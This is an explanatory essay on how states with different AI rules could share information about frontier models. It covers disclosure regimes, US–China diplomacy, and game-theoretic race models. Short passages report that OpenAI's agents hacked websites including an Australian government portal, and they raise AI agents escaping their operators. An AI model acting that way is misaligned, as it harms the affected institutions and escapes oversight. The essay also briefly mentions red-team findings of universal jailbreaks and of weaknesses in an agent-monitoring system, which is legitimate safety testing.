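# Transparency between countries with different AI rules as a means of cooperating on AI safety

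## What does transparency between states mean when their AI rules differ?

Transparency between states, in AI policy, means that governments learn facts about the most capable AI systems in one another's countries: what the systems can do, what dangers testing revealed, how much computing power went into them and what has gone wrong. A government or the company that built the system may provide these facts, either to a single foreign government office or to the public. Governments have a reason to want them because an AI system can do harm far from the country where it was developed. A model from an American or Chinese company could help a criminal in a third country break into a hospital's network, and that country's government has no say in how the company tested the model.

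Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models count therefore changes as the technology does, and some official and semi-official texts set no fixed threshold. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Beijing writing group with a co-lead at Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability, without a threshold for size or computing. Legislators tend to set a numerical threshold. California's law SB 53 covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025). The European Union sets its threshold for models "with systemic risk" at 10^25, as Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* noted in a comparison of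 eight policy frameworks as they stood in 2024. Two governments can therefore disagree about which models they are discussing. For example, a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would fall in the EU's stricter class but outside the Californian statute.

### Disclosure and limits

A transparency measure is any arrangement under which a developer or a state gives others information about its AI models, tests, computing or incidents. A limit, by contrast, restricts what anyone may build, train or release, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. A requirement to announce such a run a month ahead would be a transparency measure, because the run could go ahead even if the recipients objected.

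In arms control, arrangements of the second sort between rival states are called confidence-building measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them from traditional arms control by their intent, which is to lower risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits and reductions. That paper deals with military systems and suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control. The workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already argued for measures aimed at foundation models, the broadly trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI, so a company is usually the first to have the information another state would want.

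Companies record many of those facts in two kinds of document. A safety framework states which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A model report, which developers often call a system card, describes one model's capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards.

The distinction between disclosure and limits is somewhat less clear for safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The statute does not cap capability, but a company that has promised to hold back a dangerous model is legally bound by that promise. The company can change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

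### How national rules differ

The EU has chosen binding duties: one comprehensive statute, the AI Act, with obligations for general-purpose models that have applied since August 2025.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, Keith (2026) reported in December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. An executive order of June 2026 relies on what Fortune (2026) described as voluntary collaboration with US-based companies. States have gone further, and California imposes binding disclosure duties. The main federal attempts to override state laws have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set national rules, was still being revised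 in the House at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

China regulates AI by type of service. It has separate rules for generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like chat services and agents. Many services aimed at the public have to register with the authorities before launch, which makes the system resemble licensing.

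The UK relies on testing. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has published evaluation research on more than 30 advanced systems. It is the best-known AI safety institute, the general name for a government body that tests advanced models. The American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network that links these bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name. The World Internet Conference report notes that it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

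Japan has a law to promote AI, together with guidelines for business. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding statute, entered into force in January 2026.

Countries' rules don't have to be identical for one country's documents to be useful in another. They can be interoperable, meaning that one document or test can serve under several sets of rules. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study of China, South Korea, Singapore and the UK, describes legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. Model reports already allow some interoperability. SB 53 accepts its required disclosures as part of a larger document such as a system card, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for a model report, so a developer can write one document with both sets of requirements in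 mind.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one authority accepts another's test, audit or report as if it were its own. This goes further than interoperable rules, under which the second regulator still reads the document and reaches its own judgement. California's SB 53 has a similar provision, though it is one-way and domestic. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's. The provision covers only federal rules, so a report to a European or Korean authority would not count.

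### Four questions to ask of any measure

"Transparency" covers many arrangements, which can be compared by what information each one reveals, who receives it, when, and who checks it. The closest precedent for this approach is a table in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) that matches types of information to recipients. The paper proposes that only governments receive details of how a developer builds and deploys its models, and that governments, other developers and independent experts all receive facts about risks, harms and safeguards.

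A transparency measure may reveal capabilities, test results, safeguards, computing or incidents. Some of these are more sensitive than others, and the categories overlap. Kolt and colleagues give the example of alignment techniques, the methods that make a model behave as its developer intends. A description of these techniques is information about safety but also about how to build a better model, and it is unclear who should get it.

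The possible recipients of disclosure are the public, the developer's home regulator, a foreign government and an international body. Kolt and colleagues group governments together as "government actors". That works for domestic policy, but transparency between states requires separating home regulators from foreign ministries, because they have different powers over the developer and different uses for what they learn. Public disclosure also needs to be separated from confidential disclosure, since many objections to transparency are objections to publication in particular. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) faults the AI Act for failing to distinguish the two. The post argues that publication exposes a company to reverse engineering and competitive harm, while disclosure to an authority gives access only to specific bodies under strict legal obligations.

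What a recipient can do with information depends on when it arrives. Notice of a planned training run gives the recipient time to ask questions before the model exists. According to The Next Web, the American order of June 2026 asks companies to submit models for review 30 days before release, which leaves time for little more than testing. An incident report gives notice that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, or acted outside its authorised limits. It arrives too late to prevent that event, but perhaps early enough to prevent another.

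There may be nobody checking whether a developer's disclosures are true. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, for instance, is a voluntary common template, which 20 organisations in seven countries had used in 2025 according to *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*. The template makes answers easier to compare but does not ensure that they are true. At the other extreme, an outsider tests the company's systems from inside. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A legal penalty for false statements, which SB 53 also has, gives a developer a reason to be honest but gives the reader no way to find out whether it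 was.

### The same facts in two forms

Suppose a large developer finds, weeks before release, that its new model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in software that controls electricity grids. SB 53 requires the developer to publish, by the time of release, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The published report would therefore be accurate but rather general. A confidential notice to a foreign government about the same test could be quite different.

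| | Published model report | Confidential notice to a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | The model crossed the developer's threshold for cyberattack; safeguards now block such requests; outside evaluators took part | Which software is at risk, how often the model succeeded and with how much human help, and which ways round the safeguards still work |
| Who receives it | Anyone, including rival companies and criminals | A named office, under agreed limits on passing it on |
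| When | On or before the day of release | Weeks earlier, while grid operators can still repair the software |
| Who checks it | Readers, who can test only the public version of the model | The recipient's AI safety institute, if it gets access to the model |

Both forms are needed. The public version lets researchers and customers hold the company to what it wrote, and it reaches governments that nobody thought to notify. The confidential version contains the details needed to act, which would also help an attacker. For models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level or redacted summaries and sending fuller information to regulators and trusted third parties over secure channels.

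Something close to what the right-hand column describes has already happened. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British institute and CAISI access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The government testers found weaknesses, including "universal jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Both companies were foreign to the British institute, but they gave access voluntarily, and this did not oblige the US government to tell the British government anything.

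### Why a report to the home regulator is not yet cooperation

Since companies hold the facts, disclosure between states often takes two steps. The company reports to its own government, which then informs another. National laws mostly provide for the first step. California's SB 53 allows the state to pass reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so a foreign official could not get them through a public-records request and would have to rely on the anonymised annual summary due from January 2027.

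In Europe, too, confidentiality limits what can be shared with other countries. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls on everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and national security. This is a sensible condition for getting candid reports from companies, but it also means that passing a report abroad needs a legal basis and a recipient who will guard it equally well.

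Voluntary pledges leave a similar gap. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised public transparency, with further detail for trusted actors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that those actors include developers' home governments. Companies' own safety frameworks are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on how firmly they commit to sharing specified information with peers and governments. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 reached 90%, while seven others got 25% or less.

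Foreign officials can read a company's published report like anyone else, but they have no standing right to be informed, to ask follow-up questions, or to see what the company redacted. Their own government also has no duty in return. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocal scheme for developers, in which only those who contribute information receive it. An arrangement between states would need a similar rule, though the states need not exchange identical facts.

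The World Internet Conference report gives a rough idea of how far governments have got. It reviewed public evidence from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and judged that 10 had relatively stable arrangements for disclosure and transparency reporting, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven for cross-border risk notification, case sharing and joint exercises. The team behind the report chose the sample for its own purposes and warns against reading its judgements as a ranking. The cross-border category is also broad, so a country could score well through joint exercises without ever having warned another government about a particular model.

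## Why would states with different AI rules agree to disclose anything to each other?

A government that tells a rival about its AI systems gives something up, so it needs to expect something in return. Rivals have sometimes had good reasons to share, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives four from the history of strategic technology. Some risks are too large for any one country to manage. A country with a lead may benefit from giving away part of its technology. Openness can make unintended escalation less likely, and joint projects such as the International Space Station spread the cost. The case for disclosure about AI relies mostly on the first three reasons. Each is a separate argument and depends on a premise that holds only in some cases.

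### Harms that cross borders

The simplest argument for disclosure is that AI built in one country can harm another. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A government that learns beforehand what such agents can do has time to protect its systems.

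That explains why Australia would want the information, but the United States also needs a reason to provide it. The disclosing state must gain when the other state is safer, which is sometimes the case. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war with the US, so the Americans had a selfish reason to help. The simplicity of early versions also mattered, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, because the US could explain them without giving away weapons secrets.

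The premise fails when a danger mostly threatens other countries and disclosing it would hurt the state that discloses. If a model can break into industrial software that few American companies use, the US government has little selfish reason to warn the countries that do use it. The premise also fails when the recipient might be the attacker, who could use the same details that grid operators need for repairs. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers from third parties that both states fear, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. For instance, the US and China have already agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

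### Exchanging facts without common rules

Another argument is that disclosure needs less agreement than common limits do. To set a common limit, states have to agree on what is too dangerous, who enforces the rule and what happens to a country that breaks it. They can exchange facts while disagreeing about all of that. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly said that a proposed system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents would not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

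The two states still need to mean roughly the same thing by the terms they use in their reports, and both have to accept disclosure as a way of governing AI. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give some evidence on both conditions in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and papers released with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance approach they discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of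 the evidence pointed to different understandings.

They found strong overlap on the risks of limited transparency to users and unreliable systems, and on governance through using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, experts and officials together. Overlap was moderate on the risks of dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. It was also moderate on model evaluations, adversarial testing, external auditing, watermarking, and licensing or registration.

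On transparency, the study found that the American and Chinese documents agree that users should be able to find out about the systems they deal with. One Chinese example is a 2021 regulation that makes online services tell users about the rules behind their recommendations. Informing users in this way has little to do with one government informing another about a dangerous model. The study also has a separate category for requiring or encouraging disclosure to third parties, including the public, and found only weak overlap in it. The two countries therefore share a concern about opacity but agree much less on disclosure as a remedy.

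Even strong overlap in wording doesn't show that officials apply the words in the same way, or that either government would answer the other's questions. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that documents may not capture implementation, and that dialogue may not be most valuable where there is common ground. Their American material is also partly out of date. About 85% of the American passages came from federal executive documents, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the US government has since rescinded, features heavily among them. In China, a draft safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left it out.

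### Judging foreign models by one's own standards

Disclosure also lets each state judge a foreign model for itself. A government worried about bioweapons and one worried about political content could draw different conclusions from the same test results, and neither would have to adopt the other's priorities.

This works only if the results contain what the reader is looking for. Siddiqui and colleagues give an example of how they might not. A safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research body, placed questions about hazardous chemicals under content security, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. A model does well on such a test by avoiding forbidden content. The American documents focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. A high score on the Chinese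 test would not show this, because a model that refuses a direct request may still help someone who asks more cleverly.

A foreign reader would therefore need the questions, the answers and the methods the testers used to get the model to perform at its best, as well as staff who can interpret them. The methods are among the most sensitive things a tester knows, because they can also help a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers from language models and which some developers then built into their products.

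### Correcting what rivals believe about each other

Governments may also overestimate one another. After his September 2026 summit with President Xi Jinping, President Trump said the US led China in AI by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the summit, The Straits Times had described China as "slightly behind". If officials in either country think the other is closer to a breakthrough than it is, they may cut testing short to get there first. The Open Skies Treaty addressed a similar problem between militaries by letting members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, with sensors of an agreed resolution.

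Disclosure can ease a rival state's fears only if those fears are exaggerated and the rival believes the information. Accurate information showing that a state is further ahead than expected would alarm its rival, and in some models of technology races disclosure makes the race more dangerous.

Whether better information changes what a state does also depends on what the state wants. Suppose two states must each choose between caution, which means holding back a dangerous model until the safeguards work, and haste, which means releasing it at once. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state, and the rival's payoffs are the mirror image.

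| | Rival is cautious | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hasty** | 3 in a stag hunt, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In a stag hunt, both states do best when both are cautious, but a state that is cautious alone does worst. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, although each could catch a hare alone. Here, caution has a payoff of 4 if the rival is also cautious and 0 if it is not, while haste has a payoff of 3 if the rival is cautious and 2 if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be cautious, the expected payoff is 4*p* for caution and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for haste, so caution is better when *p* is above two thirds.

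Information about a rival can therefore change whether a state hurries or waits, even if both states wanted to wait all along. A state that thinks its rival is 50% likely to be cautious expects a payoff of 2 from caution and 2.5 from haste, so it hurries. If credible disclosures raise that probability to 80%, it expects 3.2 from caution and 2.8 from haste, so it waits.

A promise to be cautious would not be enough, because a state that plans to hurry would make the same promise to get its rival to wait, which raises its own payoff from 2 to 3. The disclosure has to include something a hasty state would find hard to fake, such as access for outside testers or a release date that others can observe.

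The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if haste against a cautious rival yields 5 and the other payoffs stay the same. Haste is then better whatever the rival does, because it yields 5 rather than 4 against a cautious rival and 2 rather than 0 against a hasty one. A state would hurry even if it were certain that its rival would be cautious. Both states end up with 2 although both would prefer 4, and learning more about each other's intentions would not change either state's choice.

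Repeated interaction can keep both states cautious. If they face the same choice many times, each can threaten to be hasty in every later round if the other is ever hasty. A state that is hasty first then gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, staying cautious is worthwhile if each state values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. The threat keeps the states cautious, but disclosure matters because neither state can punish a breach it does not see.

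Whether the US and China have reason to cooperate probably depends on the subject. Neither gains much if terrorists get help with a pathogen, or if AI agents escape from the company that runs them. But each may value a lead in general capability more than a calm race. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that China sees an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in their AI competition. If he is right, disclosures about capability would do little to slow either country down, but those about shared dangers could still be worthwhile.

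### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters also hope that disclosure will lead to firmer agreements. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on arms control. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This sequence is consistent with the supporters' hope but does not show that the talks led to the agreement.

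This argument holds only if both states want the later agreement on limits, or will come to want it. A government that opposes limits has a reason to refuse disclosure, because disclosure might lead to them. A state that wants limits risks its rival accepting disclosure as a substitute for them.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

In the arguments so far, states disclose information alongside any limits they agree on. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, studies a bargain in which one state shares knowledge in exchange for the other's restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

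In the model, two states compete over an unknown number of rounds, and one starts ahead. In each round, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery could produce "transformative AI", but nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. This breakthrough ends the game and gives the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting harm. At the end of each round, the leader can share some of what it knows with the laggard.

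Sharing a discovery halves its value to the leader. A discovery that only the leader has is worth α to it in every round, but once both states have it, each gets α/2. In one of the paper's worked cases, α is 0.9, so the leader gives up 0.45 per round for each discovery it shares, and the laggard gains the same amount.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both go back to competing. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes.

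The leader could offer money instead of knowledge, but then the gap would keep growing. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible, though for some parameter values in the model, only money works.

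In the worked case, both states accept the bargain only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it prefers to keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect appears when the stakes of the breakthrough are high and ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable. If ordinary advances are worth less, a distant laggard may drop out without a deal or accept one at any large gap. If they are worth too much, no gap leads to a deal.

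Higher stakes can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the worked example, the laggard became willing to give up the breakthrough regardless of the gap between the two sides, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

According to the abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, such bargains do not need perfect monitoring. The paper's detailed results are a little narrower. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and in another, it cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery. The bargain can hold in both versions for some parameter values, but neither version includes both kinds of secrecy. Stafford and Trager add that real agreements will often need some ability to detect large-scale cheating.

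One historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Many objected to the first draft, written by the US and the Soviet Union, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The case is suggestive, but some historians dispute that these countries agreed to forgo weapons in exchange for that access, and some studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

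The bargain seems unlikely to work between the US and China at present. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of "a year, maybe a year and a half" into the model's units of knowledge, and Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure it. The laggard would also have to accept that the leader will get the most powerful technology, after which the laggard would have no threat left. China would have to give up the race and the US would have to share technology with its main competitor, and neither has shown any interest in doing so. The model may be more relevant to smaller countries that could join the race but have not. For them, help with AI might be worth more than a small chance of winning.

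### What rivals could afford to share

A state gives up less by sharing safety knowledge than by sharing the technology itself, but it still takes risks. Bucknall and colleagues identify three: cooperation can advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software both will use. They divide the first risk into advancing the whole field and helping a rival catch up. They then rate four areas of technical work.

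| Area | Advances the whole field | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident definitions | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
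| Infrastructure, such as shared computing and testing software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification methods are more suitable areas for cooperation than the other two, though they don't strictly rank all four. Protocols rate lowest on every risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't account for how much good each kind of cooperation would do. This is a serious gap, because the safest things to share may also be the least useful. For example, countries could agree on a common definition of an AI incident while revealing almost nothing about their models, but the definition wouldn't give them any warning about each other's models.

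Evaluations covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons would be the most informative to a foreign government, but they are also the most likely to expose national secrets. Siddiqui and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the US and China discuss these subjects. Governments could do so and still protect their secrets if they first agreed on a protocol specifying which dangers everyone should test for and what result should cause alarm. Each country could then run its own tests and keep its methods to itself.

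### What Washington and Beijing object to

The American government accepts that AI has dangers but opposes common rules. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that required careful management. Daily Sabah reported that he rejects far-reaching international governance on the grounds that it could hold the US back in its race with China. An American official could add that the leading country has the most to lose from a common rule, and would lose even more if a rival signed the rule and quietly ignored it.

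This is an objection to limits, and it leaves room for disclosure. Trump went further in September, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News. He probably meant the technology itself, because the two governments agreed at the same summit to set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials also have a specific reason to guard technical details. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their outputs, a technique called distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

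China supports international rules in principle. In 2025 Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set them, The Express Tribune (2025) reported. In May 2026 China's foreign ministry said that China and the United States needed to work together on AI's development and governance, according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in Global Times (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted.

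Beijing's support is conditional, however, and it has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, The Straits Times reported. That concern is reasonable for a country that is behind, since a cap on training runs, for example, would lock in the ranking at the time of signing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department put new limits on who may use some advanced chips and servers remotely, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times. Under these conditions, even disclosure with no limits attached can hurt China, because the US could learn from a full account of China's computing how well its restrictions were working and where to tighten them.

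Other governments are less worried about losing a race. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at the same APEC summit that the lack of global governance of AI was an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue. Canada can say so more easily because it has no lead to protect. For the US and China, the easiest disclosures to agree on are those that reveal little about how either country builds its models or where it gets its chips. A warning that criminals are using a particular model to attack hospitals would reveal little about either.

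## Can revealing capabilities make a race more dangerous?

Learning how capable a rival's AI is can make a race safer or more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a mathematical model to work out when each happens. In their model, two states compete to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology, and each decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning.

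### How the race works

Each state starts with a research capability *x*, a random number between 0 and μ. A larger μ makes the two capabilities likely to be further apart. Each state then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance by the same amount, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. A state with a capability of 1.2 and safety of 0.8 has a performance of 0.4, which it could raise to 1.2 by giving up safety altogether.

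The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but luck also matters. The first state's chance of winning is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If a state's performance is 0.1 better than its rival's, it wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10 and 99% when *m* is 50.

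The winner then puts the technology to use. Its level of safety is also the probability that this goes well, so safety of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The parameter η is enmity, which measures how much a state minds losing. With η at 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, which is little better than a disaster. The first state's expected payoff is therefore

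*s*₁ × Pr(first wins) + (1 − η) × *s*₂ × Pr(second wins).

Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.8, and η is 0.9. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.44. If *m* is 10 and one state cuts its safety to 0.6, its chance of winning rises to 88% and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. If *m* is 1, the same cut raises its chance of winning only to 55%, and its expected payoff falls to 0.37.

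The other state faces the same temptation, so both keep cutting safety until neither can gain by changing its own choice. Two states that know they are equally capable stop at a safety level of 2/(*m*η), up to the maximum of 1. They are fully safe when *m* is 2, but their safety is only 0.22 when *m* is 10.

### What each state knows

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, so both choose the same level of safety. Something like this happened early in the development of the atomic bomb, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so governments could hardly tell whether their resources were enough.

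In the private-information case, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. A more capable state chooses more safety because it expects to win anyway. The danger comes from weak states, which choose less safety because their rival is probably stronger.

In the public-information case, each state knows both states' capabilities, and the gap between those capabilities matters most. If the gap is wide, the leader can be careful and still stay ahead. If it is narrow, a small reduction in safety could change who wins, so both states cut safety a lot.

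Having no information is never riskier than having private information, because a state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind is less willing to cut corners than a state that knows it is weak. But governments already know something about their own laboratories, so having no information is not an option for them. The useful comparison is between private and public information, because disclosing capabilities to rivals turns one into the other.

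Whether public or private information is safer depends on decisiveness, *m*. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information was safer when *m* was below about 6 and riskier above that. When *m* is low and luck matters a lot, two states that learn they are far apart have little reason to cut corners, and this benefit outweighs the harm done when states learn they are close. As *m* rises, a narrow gap becomes much more dangerous, and the harm eventually outweighs the benefit.

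### When the better performer always wins

As *m* approaches infinity, luck stops affecting the outcome and the state with the better performance always wins. The model then becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes competing teams of AI developers. According to the abstract, the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities. The paper's results are more mixed, because public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

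The leader chooses the highest level of safety that gives the laggard no reason to overtake it. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability and *s* its safety. If the laggard accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − η)*s*. To overtake the leader, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − η)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses safety of min(1, Δ/η).

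When η is 0.9, a lead of 0.1 gives safety of about 0.11, so the risk of disaster is 89%. A lead of 0.6 gives safety of about 0.67, so the risk is 33%. Once the lead reaches 0.9, the leader can be fully safe.

With private information, the leader does not know how far ahead it is. It chooses safety of *x*/(1 + η), again up to 1, so a leader with a capability of 1 chooses about 0.53 and the risk is 47%. If the two states disclose their capabilities, the risk rises to 89% if the laggard's capability is 0.9 and falls to 33% if it is 0.4. In this extreme case, disclosure reduces the risk only if the leader is ahead by more than about 0.47, which means the laggard's capability is below about 0.53.

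Those figures are for particular pairs of states. The table gives the average risk across all possible pairs, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams with enmity of 0.9.

| μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

A wider spread of capabilities (a larger μ) makes every case safer, but it helps most when information is private. A weak state can then win only if its rival is also weak, and the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ². Under public information, the danger comes from two states having similar capabilities, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ.

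The two papers give different thresholds for μ above which public information is riskier in this limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the threshold at ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η), which is about 2.84 when η is 0.9. The earlier formulas put it at about 1.44, and with them public information is already riskier by 8 percentage points at μ = 2. The Emery-Xu threshold therefore looks too high, although in both papers disclosure is riskier when capabilities vary enough.

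### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four Cold War cases. In one, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If the Soviet government had credibly shared the true number, the US might not have hurried.

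The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, is an example of how revealing a capability can speed up a race. The public launch showed that the Soviet programme was further along than American officials had thought. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but he did after Sputnik, and the US launched its own satellite four months later.

The other two cases are South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which did not set off a race, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up.

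These cases fit the model only loosely. The number of missiles a country builds doesn't measure how many safety checks it skips. Khrushchev's boast was public but false, so the missile race is better evidence for verified disclosure than for openness in general. The paper uses South Africa as an example of a small gap with a capable leader, which is a strange description of its position relative to the superpowers.

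### Laggards that gamble

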